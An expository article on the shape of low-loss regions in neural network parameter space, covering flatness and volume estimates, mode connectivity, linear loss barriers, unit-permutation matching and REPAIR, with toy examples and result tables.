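# The shape of low-loss regions in neural networks, and how convex and star-shaped assumptions bias flatness, volume and complexity estimates

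## Parameter space, low-loss regions and the three shape assumptions

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training searches for weights that lower the loss, which is the average gap between the network's output and the correct answer over a set of examples. With each weight as a coordinate, a network with n weights is a point in an n-dimensional parameter space. The loss landscape is the surface whose height at each point is the loss there. Research on generalization and AI safety draws conclusions from the shape of the low-loss regions: how wide they are, how much of the parameter space they fill, and whether a path can connect one trained network to another without the loss rising.

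Low-loss points are plentiful because networks usually have more weights than they need to fit their training examples. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) trained a network with 269,722 weights to perfect accuracy on the 50,000 small training images in CIFAR-10, and it classified 92 percent of new images correctly. They also showed that a network can fit its training images perfectly and still do poorly on new ones. They trained two networks of the same design on photographs of house numbers, but also rewarded the second for wrong answers on a separate set of images. Both reached 100 percent accuracy on the training images, but the first scored 97.1 percent on new images and the second 28.2 percent.

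The low-loss region is the set of all weight settings whose loss is below a chosen threshold. There is no theoretical basis for choosing a particular threshold. Huang and colleagues used 0.1. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, used 0.1 for most tasks but 0.01 for modular arithmetic, where typical losses are much smaller. They call the choice arbitrary and report that their results generally hold under other thresholds.

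The word "basin" has two meanings in this literature. Huang and colleagues mean the points near a trained network whose loss is below the threshold. Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, mean a basin of attraction, which is the set of all starting points from which training ends up at a given minimum, whatever their loss. The two differ even for a loss with a single weight, such as (w² − 1)², which has minima at w = 1 and w = −1 and a hump of height 1 between them. Moving downhill from any positive w leads to 1, so the basin of attraction of that minimum is the whole positive half-line. The low-loss region at threshold 0.1 consists of two short intervals, one from about 0.83 to 1.15 and the other its mirror image. At threshold 2, which is above the hump, the low-loss region is a single interval from about −1.55 to 1.55, while the basins of attraction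 are unchanged. From here on, "basin" without qualification means a low-loss region around a trained network.

### Connected, star-shaped and convex

A set is connected if any two of its points can be joined by a path, straight or curved, that stays inside the set. A flat ring, like a washer, is connected because a path can go around the hole. But no point in the ring can be joined to all the others by straight lines that stay inside the ring, because the line to the point opposite crosses the hole.

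A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, as a filled disc does. A set is star-shaped if it has at least one point, called a centre, that can be joined to every other point by a straight segment inside the set. A plus sign is star-shaped, with its centre at the crossing, but it is not convex, because the segment from its top to its right-hand end crosses the empty corner between them.

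Each property implies the weaker ones. A convex set is a star-shaped set in which every point can serve as the centre, as Sonthalia, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2024) note in *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?*, and a star-shaped set is connected because a path through the centre joins any two points. However, straight lines from a point that is not a centre can miss much of a star-shaped set. From the tip of one arm of a thin plus sign, they cover that arm and the opposite one but almost nothing of the other two, so an area estimate based on them would be about half the true value.

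### What measurements assume about the region

Nobody can inspect a region with millions of dimensions point by point, so measures of flatness and volume put a simpler shape in its place. The strictest choice is an ellipsoid. Near a minimum θ* one replaces the loss by a parabola,

L(θ* + x) ≈ L(θ*) + ½(λ₁x₁² + … + λₙxₙ²),

where the xᵢ are distances from the minimum along n perpendicular directions and the λᵢ are the curvatures in those directions. The curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The points at which this parabola rises by less than ε form an ellipsoid whose half-width in direction i is √(2ε/λᵢ). With ε = 0.01, a curvature of 2 gives a half-width of 0.1, and a curvature of 0.02 gives a half-width of 1. A curvature of zero gives an infinite half-width, which is awkward, because ReLU networks always have such directions. Some definitions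 of flatness use the same second derivatives without computing any volume: Josz (2025), in *On the geometry of flat minima*, lists versions based on the sum of the λᵢ and on the largest of them.

A looser assumption is that the region is convex, whatever its outline. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) defines a basin as a convex set on which the loss stays close to its average and outside which it rises. The definition requires convexity because earlier work had found curved low-loss paths between any two trained networks, so allowing curved paths would have put all of them into one basin. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) defines the related ε-convex basin as a convex set in which the loss at a weighted average of several points exceeds the weighted average of their losses by at most ε. When ε = 0, the loss is a convex function on that set,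 which is a stronger condition than the set being convex.

The weakest of the three assumptions is that the region is star-shaped about the anchor, the trained network from which the measurement starts. Huang and colleagues measured the distance from the anchor to the point where the loss passes the threshold in random directions, and computed a volume from these distances. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) showed in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that this procedure measures the largest star-shaped set about the anchor that stays below the threshold, and they defined a neighbourhood as that set. The definition assumes nothing about the shape of the whole region unless the set's volume is used to estimate the region's volume. Fan and colleagues point out that this estimate is always too low.

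### A toy network and its symmetries

Take a network with one input x, one output and two hidden units without biases. Each unit multiplies the input by its incoming weight w, applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero, and multiplies the result by its outgoing weight a. The output is the sum:

f(x) = a₁·max(0, w₁x) + a₂·max(0, w₂x).

If the first unit has (incoming, outgoing) weights (1, 1) and the second has (−1, −1), the network computes f(x) = x. For x = 3, the first unit contributes 3 and the second contributes 0, while for x = −3 they contribute 0 and −3. In the order (w₁, a₁, w₂, a₂), these weights are the point (1, 1, −1, −1) in a four-dimensional parameter space.

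Swapping the two units gives the point (−1, −1, 1, 1), at a distance of 4 from the old one. The function is still f(x) = x, because the sum has the same two terms in the other order. This is called permutation symmetry. A layer of d units has d! orderings, or about 10⁸⁹ for 64 units, and a trained network generally has that many copies at different points in parameter space for each such layer.

ReLU networks also have a rescaling symmetry. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c, so a unit with weights (2, ½), or (c, 1/c) for any positive c, computes the same function as one with weights (1, 1). In the plane of w₁ and a₁, these weights form one branch of the hyperbola w₁a₁ = 1. The second unit has its own hyperbola, and together the two give a curved two-dimensional sheet through (1, 1, −1, −1). Every network on this sheet computes f(x) = x. The swapped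 network lies on another such sheet.

Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, proved that for standard ReLU architectures, any function-preserving map of the whole parameter space is a combination of reorderings and positive rescalings, provided the map is quasianalytic (roughly, so smooth that its behaviour near one point fixes it everywhere). By their count, each hidden unit removes one effective dimension. The toy network has four weights and two units, which leaves two dimensions: the slope of f for positive inputs, w₁a₁, and the slope for negative inputs, w₂a₂. Particular networks can have further freedom, because the theorem only covers maps that preserve the function everywhere in parameter space. For example, when a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weight can take any value.

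Other architectures have other symmetries. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists sign flips for networks that use tanh instead of ReLU. It also describes a much larger family of symmetries for the attention layers of language models, where one set of weights can be multiplied by any invertible matrix if a second set is changed to compensate.

Rescaling can make the volume of a low-loss region infinite. Suppose the threshold lets the toy network's slope w₁a₁ vary between 0.9 and 1.1. The low-loss region is then the strip between two hyperbolas. It gets thinner as w₁ grows, but its area from w₁ = 1 to w₁ = R is 0.2·ln R, which grows without limit as R does. Scherlis and Belrose avoid such infinities by defining a neighbourhood's size as its probability under the distribution of initial weights, under which distant points count for very little.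 Rescaling also changes how sharp a minimum looks, and *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* uses this to build equivalent networks at arbitrarily sharper minima.

### Volume in many dimensions

Doubling the sides of a square multiplies its area by four, and doubling the sides of a cube multiplies its volume by eight. In n dimensions, doubling any shape's width in every direction multiplies its volume by 2ⁿ, because each direction contributes a factor of two. A ball of radius r has volume cₙrⁿ, where cₙ is the volume of the ball of radius 1. For the CIFAR-10 network with 269,722 weights, doubling every width of a region would multiply its volume by a number with about 81,000 digits.

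Far smaller differences in width also produce enormous volume ratios. In that many dimensions, a 9 percent increase in every width raises the volume by more than 10,000 orders of magnitude. Huang and colleagues reported a gap of at least 10,000 orders of magnitude between the basins of well-generalizing and badly generalizing networks on the house-number photographs, and they remark that the differences in width in their pictures do not look dramatic. A measurement that gets every width wrong by 9 percent therefore gets the volume wrong by a similar factor.

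Such volumes are useful only as logarithms. Scherlis and Belrose estimate a chance of one in 10 to the power 360 million that weights drawn from the initialization distribution of Pythia 31M, a small language model, would behave nearly the same as its trained weights. For a region of radius r in the space of n weights, the logarithm of the volume includes the term n·log r, so halving the region's width in every direction lowers the logarithm by n bits, one for each weight. The logarithm can therefore also measure how precisely a network has to be specified.

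### Flat minima and the volume hypothesis

That link between width and precision is the core of the flat-minima idea, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) set out in *Flat Minima*. A flat minimum is "a large connected region in weight-space where the error remains approximately constant". Many of the network's weights can be given with low precision there, so the network takes fewer bits to describe, counts as simpler, and should overfit less. The definition requires the region to be connected, but not convex. For their algorithm, however, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber replaced the region with a convex box centred on the network, with edges parallel to the weight axes, "to simplify the algorithm".

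In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) propose the volume hypothesis, which is that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well fill far more of parameter space than those that generalize badly. Under this hypothesis, training finds good settings mainly because of this difference in volume, and how gradient descent moves through the space is secondary.

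Researchers differ on which volume the volume hypothesis refers to. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) mean the total volume of all parameter settings that have zero training error and generalize well. They contrast this with the work of Scherlis and Belrose and of Fan and colleagues, who study the volume of individual low-loss basins. The two measures can differ, because many small basins may together have more volume than one large basin. Pakman and colleagues also doubt that volume is the fundamental explanation, because whether a network generalizes depends on the test data as well as the training set. They prefer to see the hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias, the tendency of random weights to produce simple functions.

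The volume argument depends on whether "basin" means a basin of attraction or a low-loss region. Wu and colleagues made an early version of the argument using basins of attraction. If training only moves downhill, the chance of reaching a minimum is the chance of starting in its basin of attraction, so the basin's volume almost directly determines that chance. The same reasoning does not apply to low-loss regions, because training rarely starts inside one. The claim that training still favours larger low-loss regions is empirical, and tests so far have given conflicting results.

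People care about both ideas because training data do not settle how a network will behave on inputs that nobody checked. If several kinds of network fit the data, comparing volumes seems to show which kind to expect. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety is often discussed, describes settling into flat basins as the forum's standard explanation for good generalization, but disputes that broad basins are the whole story. Similar reasoning appears in arguments about whether training will produce an AI system that deceives its developers. Such arguments require knowing which of two regions is larger, and the answer can depend on whether one measures an ellipsoid, a convex set or the part visible from a single trained network.

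## Curved low-loss paths between separately trained networks

Two networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, usually end up far apart in parameter space, and the loss on the straight line between them is high. In 2018 two groups independently found curves between such networks along which the loss stays low. This property is called mode connectivity, where a "mode" is a solution that training has found. Before then, researchers tended to picture trained networks as the bottoms of separate valleys, because of the distance between them and the high loss on the straight line.

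### Two ways to find a curve

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, keep two trained networks w₁ and w₂ fixed and train a third point θ, which determines the curve between them. In one version the curve is a chain of two straight segments that meet at θ. In the other it is a Bézier curve, which bends towards θ without passing through it:

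φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂, with t running from 0 to 1.

At each training step, the algorithm picks a random t, measures the loss of the network at φ(t) on a batch of examples, and adjusts θ to lower that loss. Over many steps, this reduces the average loss along the curve. The table gives the test errors, in percent, that Garipov and colleagues report for image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and CIFAR-100, which has 100.

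| Network and data | Worse of the two ends | Highest on the Bézier curve | Highest on the two-segment chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 7.01 | 7.01 | 7.28 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 5.74 | 6.24 | 7.35 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 4.56 | 4.83 | 10.38 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 29.94 | 31.23 | 30.92 |

The error on the straight line between the two VGG-16 networks for CIFAR-10 reached 90 percent, the same as random guessing. The four Bézier curves were between 1.5 and 2.1 times as long as the straight line.

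Rescaling alone can produce paths that look like the trained curves if one checks only accuracy. In ReLU networks without batch normalization, such a path shrinks the first network's weights to zero and then grows the second network's weights from zero. If the biases shrink at the right rates, all outputs shrink by the same factor, so the largest output stays the largest and accuracy does not change until the weights reach zero. But the training loss rises substantially along the path. The trained curves also keep the loss low, and they pass through networks that make different predictions. For a ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, averaging the predictions of 50 networks along a chain gave an error of 21.03 percent, against 22.0 percent for the two ends alone.

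Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, start from a chain of points spaced evenly along the straight line between two trained networks. Each point moves downhill only at right angles to the chain, so the points cannot slide back to the two ends. The algorithm keeps respacing the points and inserts new ones wherever the loss between two neighbours is much higher than expected from their own losses. Draxler and colleagues connected ten networks of each architecture this way. A path from A to B followed by a path from B to C is also a path from A to C, so they could replace a high-loss path with a detour through other networks.

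For DenseNet-40-12 on CIFAR-10, the average training loss was 0.0008 at the ends of the path and 0.0046 at its highest point, and the test error rose from 5.6 to 6.0 percent. The peaks were generally lower in deeper and wider networks and higher on harder data. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, the training loss rose from 0.043 at the ends to 0.298 at the peak. If the low-loss region is defined as training loss below 0.1, both ends of that path are inside the region, but the path leaves it. The region may still be connected, because the search only finds an upper limit on how far the loss has to rise, and a lower path may exist. Draxler and colleagues conjecture that it is connected.

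### From curves to simplexes

Two networks can have many such curves between them. Garipov and colleagues trained two chains between the same pair of VGG-16 networks, starting both bends at the midpoint. The bends ended up 29.6 apart, although the networks themselves were only 50 apart.

Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, looked for whole families of low-loss curves. They used simplexes, which extend the triangle and the tetrahedron to any number of dimensions. A simplex is the set of all weighted averages of its corner points. Each trained network forms a simplex with the same set of connecting points, so the simplexes share a face. The algorithm trains the connecting points one at a time. It lowers the average loss of five networks drawn at random from the simplexes, with a small reward for volume that keeps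 the simplexes from shrinking.

With two VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, the volume fell from a maximum of about 10⁵ to about 10⁻⁴ at the eleventh connecting point. Benton and colleagues drew 25 networks from each structure, all with training accuracy above 98 percent. They conclude that the connecting low-loss set has at least ten dimensions. The paper also uses the phrase "upper bound" in one place, but the experiment can only support a lower bound, since a different search might find more directions. These volumes are ten-dimensional, and a ten-dimensional simplex has zero volume in a parameter space with millions of dimensions.

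### Why one spare unit can be enough

The toy network from the previous section, which adds the outputs of two ReLU units, shows how such paths can arise. Suppose the training data are x = 1 and x = −1, with correct outputs 1 and −1. Fitting the first example requires a unit with a positive incoming weight, because a unit with a negative one outputs zero when x = 1. Fitting the second requires a unit with a negative incoming weight. With exactly two units, each unit fits one example, and its incoming and outgoing weights must multiply to 1.

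The original network has units (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and its swapped copy has (−1, −1) and (1, 1). On any path between them, the first unit's incoming weight goes from 1 to −1, so it is zero at some point. At that point, only the second unit can produce a nonzero output, and it outputs zero for at least one of the two inputs. The squared error on that input is 1, so the average loss is at least ½. The zero-loss set therefore has two disconnected pieces.

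A third unit changes this. In the table below, each pair gives a unit's (incoming, outgoing) weights, and each row differs from the one above by a single straight move.

| Move | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Spare unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Copy unit 1's incoming weight into the spare | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Shift the outgoing weight from unit 1 to the spare | (1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) |
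| Change unit 1's incoming weight to −1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Shift the outgoing weight from unit 2 to unit 1 | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Change unit 2's incoming weight to 1 | (−1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Shift the outgoing weight from the spare to unit 2 | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Return the spare to zero | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The loss is zero along the whole path. A unit whose outgoing weight is zero contributes nothing, so its incoming weight can change freely, even through zero. When the outgoing weights of two units shift, say from 1 and 0 to 0.7 and 0.3, the units have the same incoming weight, so their total contribution stays the same. The path is about 10.2 long. The straight line between its ends has length 4, but it passes through a network that outputs zero for every input. Draxler and colleagues describe the same kind of exchange for a small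 network that computes XOR.

*Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) considers a network that is just wide enough to reach zero loss and has only one solution, apart from reorderings of its units. It proves that adding one unit to each layer joins all the reordered copies into a single connected set. With one hidden layer, the set consists of flat pieces that meet each other. There are 12 pieces when a two-unit network gets a third unit, and 60 when a three-unit network gets a fourth. The theorem covers smooth activation functions but not ReLU, whose rescaling symmetry would need separate treatment.

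A connected solution set can still be hard to find. In one experiment, the smallest network that could reach zero loss had four units. Networks with five units reached it from only some of 50 random starts, while networks with 45 units did so consistently.

Larger networks often have many more units than they need. Şimşek and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Kuditipudi and colleagues that paths made of straight segments, with low loss throughout, connect ReLU networks that can lose half their units with little increase in loss.

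### Dimension and connectedness in theory

Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, worked out how many dimensions the zero-loss set should have. Fitting a training example exactly imposes one equation on the weights, and each equation normally removes one dimension, so n weights and d examples leave n − d dimensions. If the network has several outputs, each output of each example counts as a separate equation. Cooper proved this for smooth activation functions, though the data may first need an arbitrarily small change and the set may be empty. At a zero-loss minimum, the Hessian has d positive eigenvalues, and the other n − d are zero.

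The two-unit toy network has four weights and two examples, which leaves two dimensions. This agrees with the two-dimensional sheets in the previous section, even though ReLU is not smooth. More examples of the function f(x) = x would add equations but remove no dimensions, because the network already satisfies them. The small change to the data rules out such coincidences, because the toy network could no longer fit all the examples if one of the extra answers were slightly off.

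For a real classifier, the dimension count depends on what one treats as a constraint. The CIFAR-10 network of Huang and colleagues has 269,722 weights and was trained on 50,000 images, so fitting one number per image would leave 219,722 dimensions. Fitting exact values for all ten outputs per image would require solving 500,000 equations, more than there are weights, so one would not expect an exact fit to exist. The network can still classify every training image correctly, because the correct output only has to be the largest. In *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), Cooper notes that real networks usually have only modestly more weights than they need, and that this is the hardest overparameterized case for theory.

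The number of dimensions does not determine whether the set is connected, as the two separate sheets of the toy network show. Proofs of connectedness usually require very wide networks. *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2019) proves that the low-loss region is connected at every threshold if the first hidden layer has twice as many units as there are training examples. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) reduces this to one more unit than the number of examples, which would be 50,001 units for CIFAR-10. It also shows that with one unit fewer the region can be disconnected, again using a network and its copy with two units swapped. The connectedness result requires a strictly increasing or decreasing activation function, such as leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero. It also requires the later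 layers to get narrower towards the output.

Freeman and Bruna (2016), in *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization*, allowed the loss to rise a little along the path. They proved that for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a penalty on large weights, the necessary rise shrinks towards zero as the layer gets wider, at a rate that depends on how smooth the relation between inputs and answers is.

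Baturin (2026), in *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives an explicit rate. For inputs with n ≥ 2 dimensions and a hidden layer of m units, two nearly optimal networks have a path between them on which the loss rises by at most a constant times m^(−1/(n+1)). The assumptions are fairly restrictive:

- The network has one hidden layer, one output and no biases.
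- The loss is convex in the output and has a bounded slope. Cross-entropy qualifies, but squared error does not.
- Each unit's incoming weights form a vector of length at most 1.
- Training also penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the outgoing weights.

The proof uses a spare unit in the same way as the toy example. Shifting an outgoing weight between two identical units does not change the penalty, because the absolute values still have the same sum.

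The rate is useful only for inputs with few dimensions. With two-dimensional inputs (n = 2), halving the bound takes eight times as many units. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so halving the bound would take 2³⁰⁷³ times as many. The actual rise in loss can be far smaller than the bound. On small artificial datasets, Baturin found paths with a rise of at most 0.0000166 for all 720 pairs of networks with 16 or more units. The theorem is about the existence of paths, and Baturin does not claim that gradient descent would follow them.

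Some proofs also describe the shape of the path. Lin, Li and Wu (2024), in *Exploring Neural Network Landscapes*, studied ReLU networks with m units that learn to imitate a network with M units whose weight vectors are perpendicular to each other. If m is at least 2M − 1, a path of at most four straight segments connects any two zero-loss solutions. When m is large, two segments are enough for most randomly chosen pairs. With M = 4 and m = 100, their formula gives a probability of at least 98.9 percent that two are enough. In wide networks trained by gradient descent, they also found paths hardly longer than the straight line, and a path can be that short even when the loss on the straight line is high.

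### Transformers and newer optimizers

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Loss Space in Neural Networks is Continuous and Fully Connected*, moved one network's weights towards another's in small steps. After each step, they rescaled the weights to their original spread, because averaging unrelated networks shrinks it, and then trained briefly to bring the loss back down. They did this for 200 pairs of LeNet5 networks on handwritten digits, 40 pairs of ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 and 10 pairs of compact transformers on CIFAR-10, and the training loss stayed below 0.1 on all these paths. For ResNet18 and the transformer, they had to move the layers in a carefully chosen order. The method failed in its usual configuration on ResNet18 networks trained with the Adam optimizer, which they attribute to sharp minima.

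These paths connect pairs of sampled networks, with each pair trained using the same settings. They make it more plausible that the whole low-loss region is connected, but they cannot prove it, because the region also contains networks that ordinary training rarely or never reaches.

Tian and colleagues also conclude that the low-loss region has as many dimensions as the full parameter space. This is true for any threshold above the minimum because the loss is continuous, so any network strictly below the threshold is surrounded by a small ball of networks that are also below it. The conclusion is compatible with Cooper's result, which concerns a loss of exactly zero. The experiment by Tian and colleagues is weaker evidence for the conclusion than the continuity argument, because they measured how many dimensions the directions of their paths span, and a region can have fewer dimensions than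 it spans. For example, points on a corkscrew span three dimensions, although the corkscrew is a one-dimensional curve.

*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the choice of optimizer affects how solutions are connected. AdamW, a standard optimizer, tends to limit the size of the largest weight when it converges. Muon, a newer one, limits how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for sufficiently wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the zero-loss solutions within either limit form a connected set. The two sets may or may not overlap. They also constructed a case with two hidden units in which AdamW and Muon solutions lie in separate pieces of the zero-loss set, and every path between them reaches a loss of at least ½.

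They then trained GPT-2-style language models with about 30 million weights on five text datasets. Along the straight line between two models trained with the same optimizer, the loss rose by 0.18 to 0.45, even after they matched the models' units. Adding one trained bend to the line reduced the rise to between 0.01 and 0.06. In models with about 50 million weights, they also found a path from an AdamW solution to a Muon solution. Along this path, the validation loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55, while the weight matrices gradually changed from the pattern typical of AdamW to that of Muon.

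### What a path leaves open

Finding a low-loss path does not show how much of parameter space the low-loss region fills, because a path has zero volume. If the path stays strictly below the threshold, some of the space around it is also low-loss, but the width of that space is unknown, and width affects volume far more than length does. In n-dimensional parameter space, the points within a small distance r of a smooth curve of length ℓ fill a volume of roughly ℓ·cₙ₋₁·rⁿ⁻¹, where cₙ₋₁ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n − 1 dimensions. This volume is proportional to ℓ, but doubling r multiplies it by 2ⁿ⁻¹.

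Curved low-loss paths matter for measurements along straight lines from one trained network, because these measurements miss parts of the low-loss region that a straight line can't reach without leaving it. In the toy network with a spare unit, the original and its swapped copy belong to the same connected zero-loss set, but a straight line from the original to the copy leaves that set immediately.

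Networks on a low-loss path can also perform differently on new data. On the Wide ResNet chain in the first table, the training error was zero everywhere, yet the test error rose from about 4.5 percent at the ends to 10.38 percent at its worst point. Tian and colleagues saw the test loss of ResNet18 rise along paths where the training loss stayed low. But when they moved a ResNet18 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, towards smaller weights with further training, its test accuracy rose from 69.76 to 70.55 percent. Zhang and colleagues found that models in the middle of their AdamW–Muon paths did better on text from other datasets than the losses at the two ends would predict.

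## Loss barriers on the straight line between two networks

A straight line between two networks is easier to examine than a curved path, because nobody has to search for it. One averages the two sets of weights in varying proportions and measures the loss of each resulting network. The usual summary of these measurements is the loss barrier. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, define it as the largest amount by which the loss on the line exceeds the weighted average of the losses at its ends:

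The loss barrier between two networks with parameters θ₁ and θ₂ is the largest amount by which the loss L on the straight line between them exceeds the linear interpolation of their two losses: B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 of { L((1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂) − [(1 − t)L(θ₁) + tL(θ₂)] }.

An older version of the formula subtracts the plain average of the two end losses. The two versions agree when both ends have the same loss. If the ends have losses of 0.1 and 0.3 and the loss changes at a constant rate between them, the formula above gives a barrier of zero and the older one gives 0.1. Two networks are linearly connected if the barrier between them is close to zero.

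A barrier can separate two networks that compute the same function, such as the toy network (1, 1, −1, −1) and its swapped copy (−1, −1, 1, 1). A fraction t of the way along the line between them, each weight is 1 − 2t times its original value. Both the incoming and outgoing weights are scaled this way, so the network outputs (1 − 2t)²x, which is zero for every input at the midpoint. With the two training examples from the previous section, the average squared error is 0 at both ends and 1 at the midpoint, so the barrier is 1. Swapping the copy's two units back removes the barrier.

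### Copies that branch from one training run

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, studied barriers between networks with a shared history. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with the images in different random orders and with different random distortions. They measured the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the finished copies, and counted the copies as linearly connected if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points. The table shows how early the copies could be made and still end up linearly connected, judged by test error. MNIST is a set of images of handwritten digits.

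| Network | Data | Earliest branching point | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | initialization | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

When the copies branched at initialization, the error on the line between them rose to the level of random guessing for every network except LeNet. Copies that branch later have less time to drift apart, which might have explained their lower barriers. Frankle and colleagues tested this by training copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length run after branching, and the barriers were indistinguishable from before. For the ImageNet networks, the timing depends on whether error is measured on the training set or the test set. By training error, the ResNet-50 copies had to branch later to connect,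 and the Inception-v3 copies did not connect at any branching point tested.

### Reordering the units

Branched copies inherit their units in the same order. Networks from different random starts have no common order, so the barrier between them could be of the same kind as in the toy example. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that it mostly is. They proposed that in sufficiently wide networks, one can reorder the units of most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) so that almost no barrier remains between any two of them. SGD is the standard training method, and it lowers the loss on one small random batch of examples at a time.

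Separately trained networks may be roughly shuffled copies of each other, differing mainly in the order of their units. Trying every order to test this is infeasible, since even a single layer of 16 units has about 2 × 10¹³ possible orders. Experiments with more than 3,000 networks instead compared barriers between separately trained networks with barriers between shuffled copies of one trained network. The two kinds of barrier had similar heights and changed in similar ways with width and depth, as expected if separately trained networks are roughly shuffled copies.

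The comparison is weakest for deep networks. The error on the line between VGG-16 networks again rose to the level of random guessing, which any badly mismatched pair could reach. Entezari and colleagues' search algorithm also failed to lower the barrier between shuffled copies of the same deep network, even though a perfect reordering exists, so a failed search is little evidence against the conjecture.

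They also proved a bound for two untrained ReLU networks with random weights, each with d inputs and one hidden layer of h units. The hidden units of one network can be reordered so that the output on the line between the networks differs from the weighted average of their two outputs by at most about h^(−1/(2d+4)), ignoring logarithmic factors. With two inputs, halving this bound takes 256 times as many hidden units.

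Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, developed faster ways to find a good order. The quickest is weight matching, which reorders network B so that its weights are as close as possible to those of network A. Reordering does not change the length of B's weight vector, so this is the same as maximizing the dot product of the two weight vectors. In the toy example the dot product is −4 before the swap and 4 after it, so weight matching picks the swap. For deeper networks, the algorithm works as follows:

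1. Start with the units of B in their existing order.
2. Choose a hidden layer and hold the order of all other layers fixed. For each unit of A and each unit of B in this layer, compute the dot product of their incoming weights and add the dot product of their outgoing weights.
3. Pair each unit of A with a different unit of B so that the total of these scores is as high as possible. Standard algorithms solve this assignment problem exactly.
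4. Reorder B's layer to match, and move on to another layer.
5. Repeat until no layer changes.

The algorithm goes through the layers several times because reordering one layer also reorders the inputs of the next. The total score never falls, so the algorithm eventually stops, but it may not have found the best order. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best order is NP-hard for networks with more than one hidden layer, which means no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

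Weight matching takes between seconds and a few minutes and needs no training data. A second method, activation matching, pairs units that respond similarly to the training examples. A third method learns an order for the units by lowering the loss at the midpoint between the two networks. It gave the best results but took far more computation.

With these methods, Ainsworth and colleagues removed the barrier between networks trained on MNIST. With weight matching they also removed it between very wide ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the first time anyone had done so for separately trained ResNets. On ImageNet, matching lowered the barrier by 67 percent. They constructed networks that no reordering can connect linearly, so the conjecture can only hold for the solutions that training tends to find.

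### Repairing the averaged network

Matched units are usually similar but not identical, and averaging them weakens their signal. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, found that the values of two matched units typically have a correlation of about 0.4 across inputs. For two units with values X₁ and X₂, equal variance and correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

Var((X₁ + X₂)/2) = ½(1 + ρ)·Var(X₁).

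With ρ = 0.4, the averaged unit keeps 70 percent of the variance. This calculation is exact only for the first layer, but in experiments the drop in variance grew with depth. In the last layers of a 35-layer averaged network, the units hardly responded to changes in the input, so the network could no longer distinguish between inputs.

The repair restores the lost variation. Jordan and colleagues ran about 5,000 training examples through the networks and recorded the mean and standard deviation of each unit. They then rescaled and shifted each unit of the averaged network so that its mean and standard deviation equalled the weighted averages of those in the two original networks. The table gives the midpoint network's accuracy in percent.

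| Networks and data | After alignment | After alignment and repair |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 66.0 | 94.1 |
| ResNet-20 at 8 times the usual width, batch normalization, CIFAR-10 | 32.3 | 94.4 |
| ResNet-20 at 8 times the usual width, layer normalization, CIFAR-10 | 90.3 | 93.2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | below 1 | 56.5 |
| ResNet-50 at twice the usual width, ImageNet | below 1 | 64.2 |

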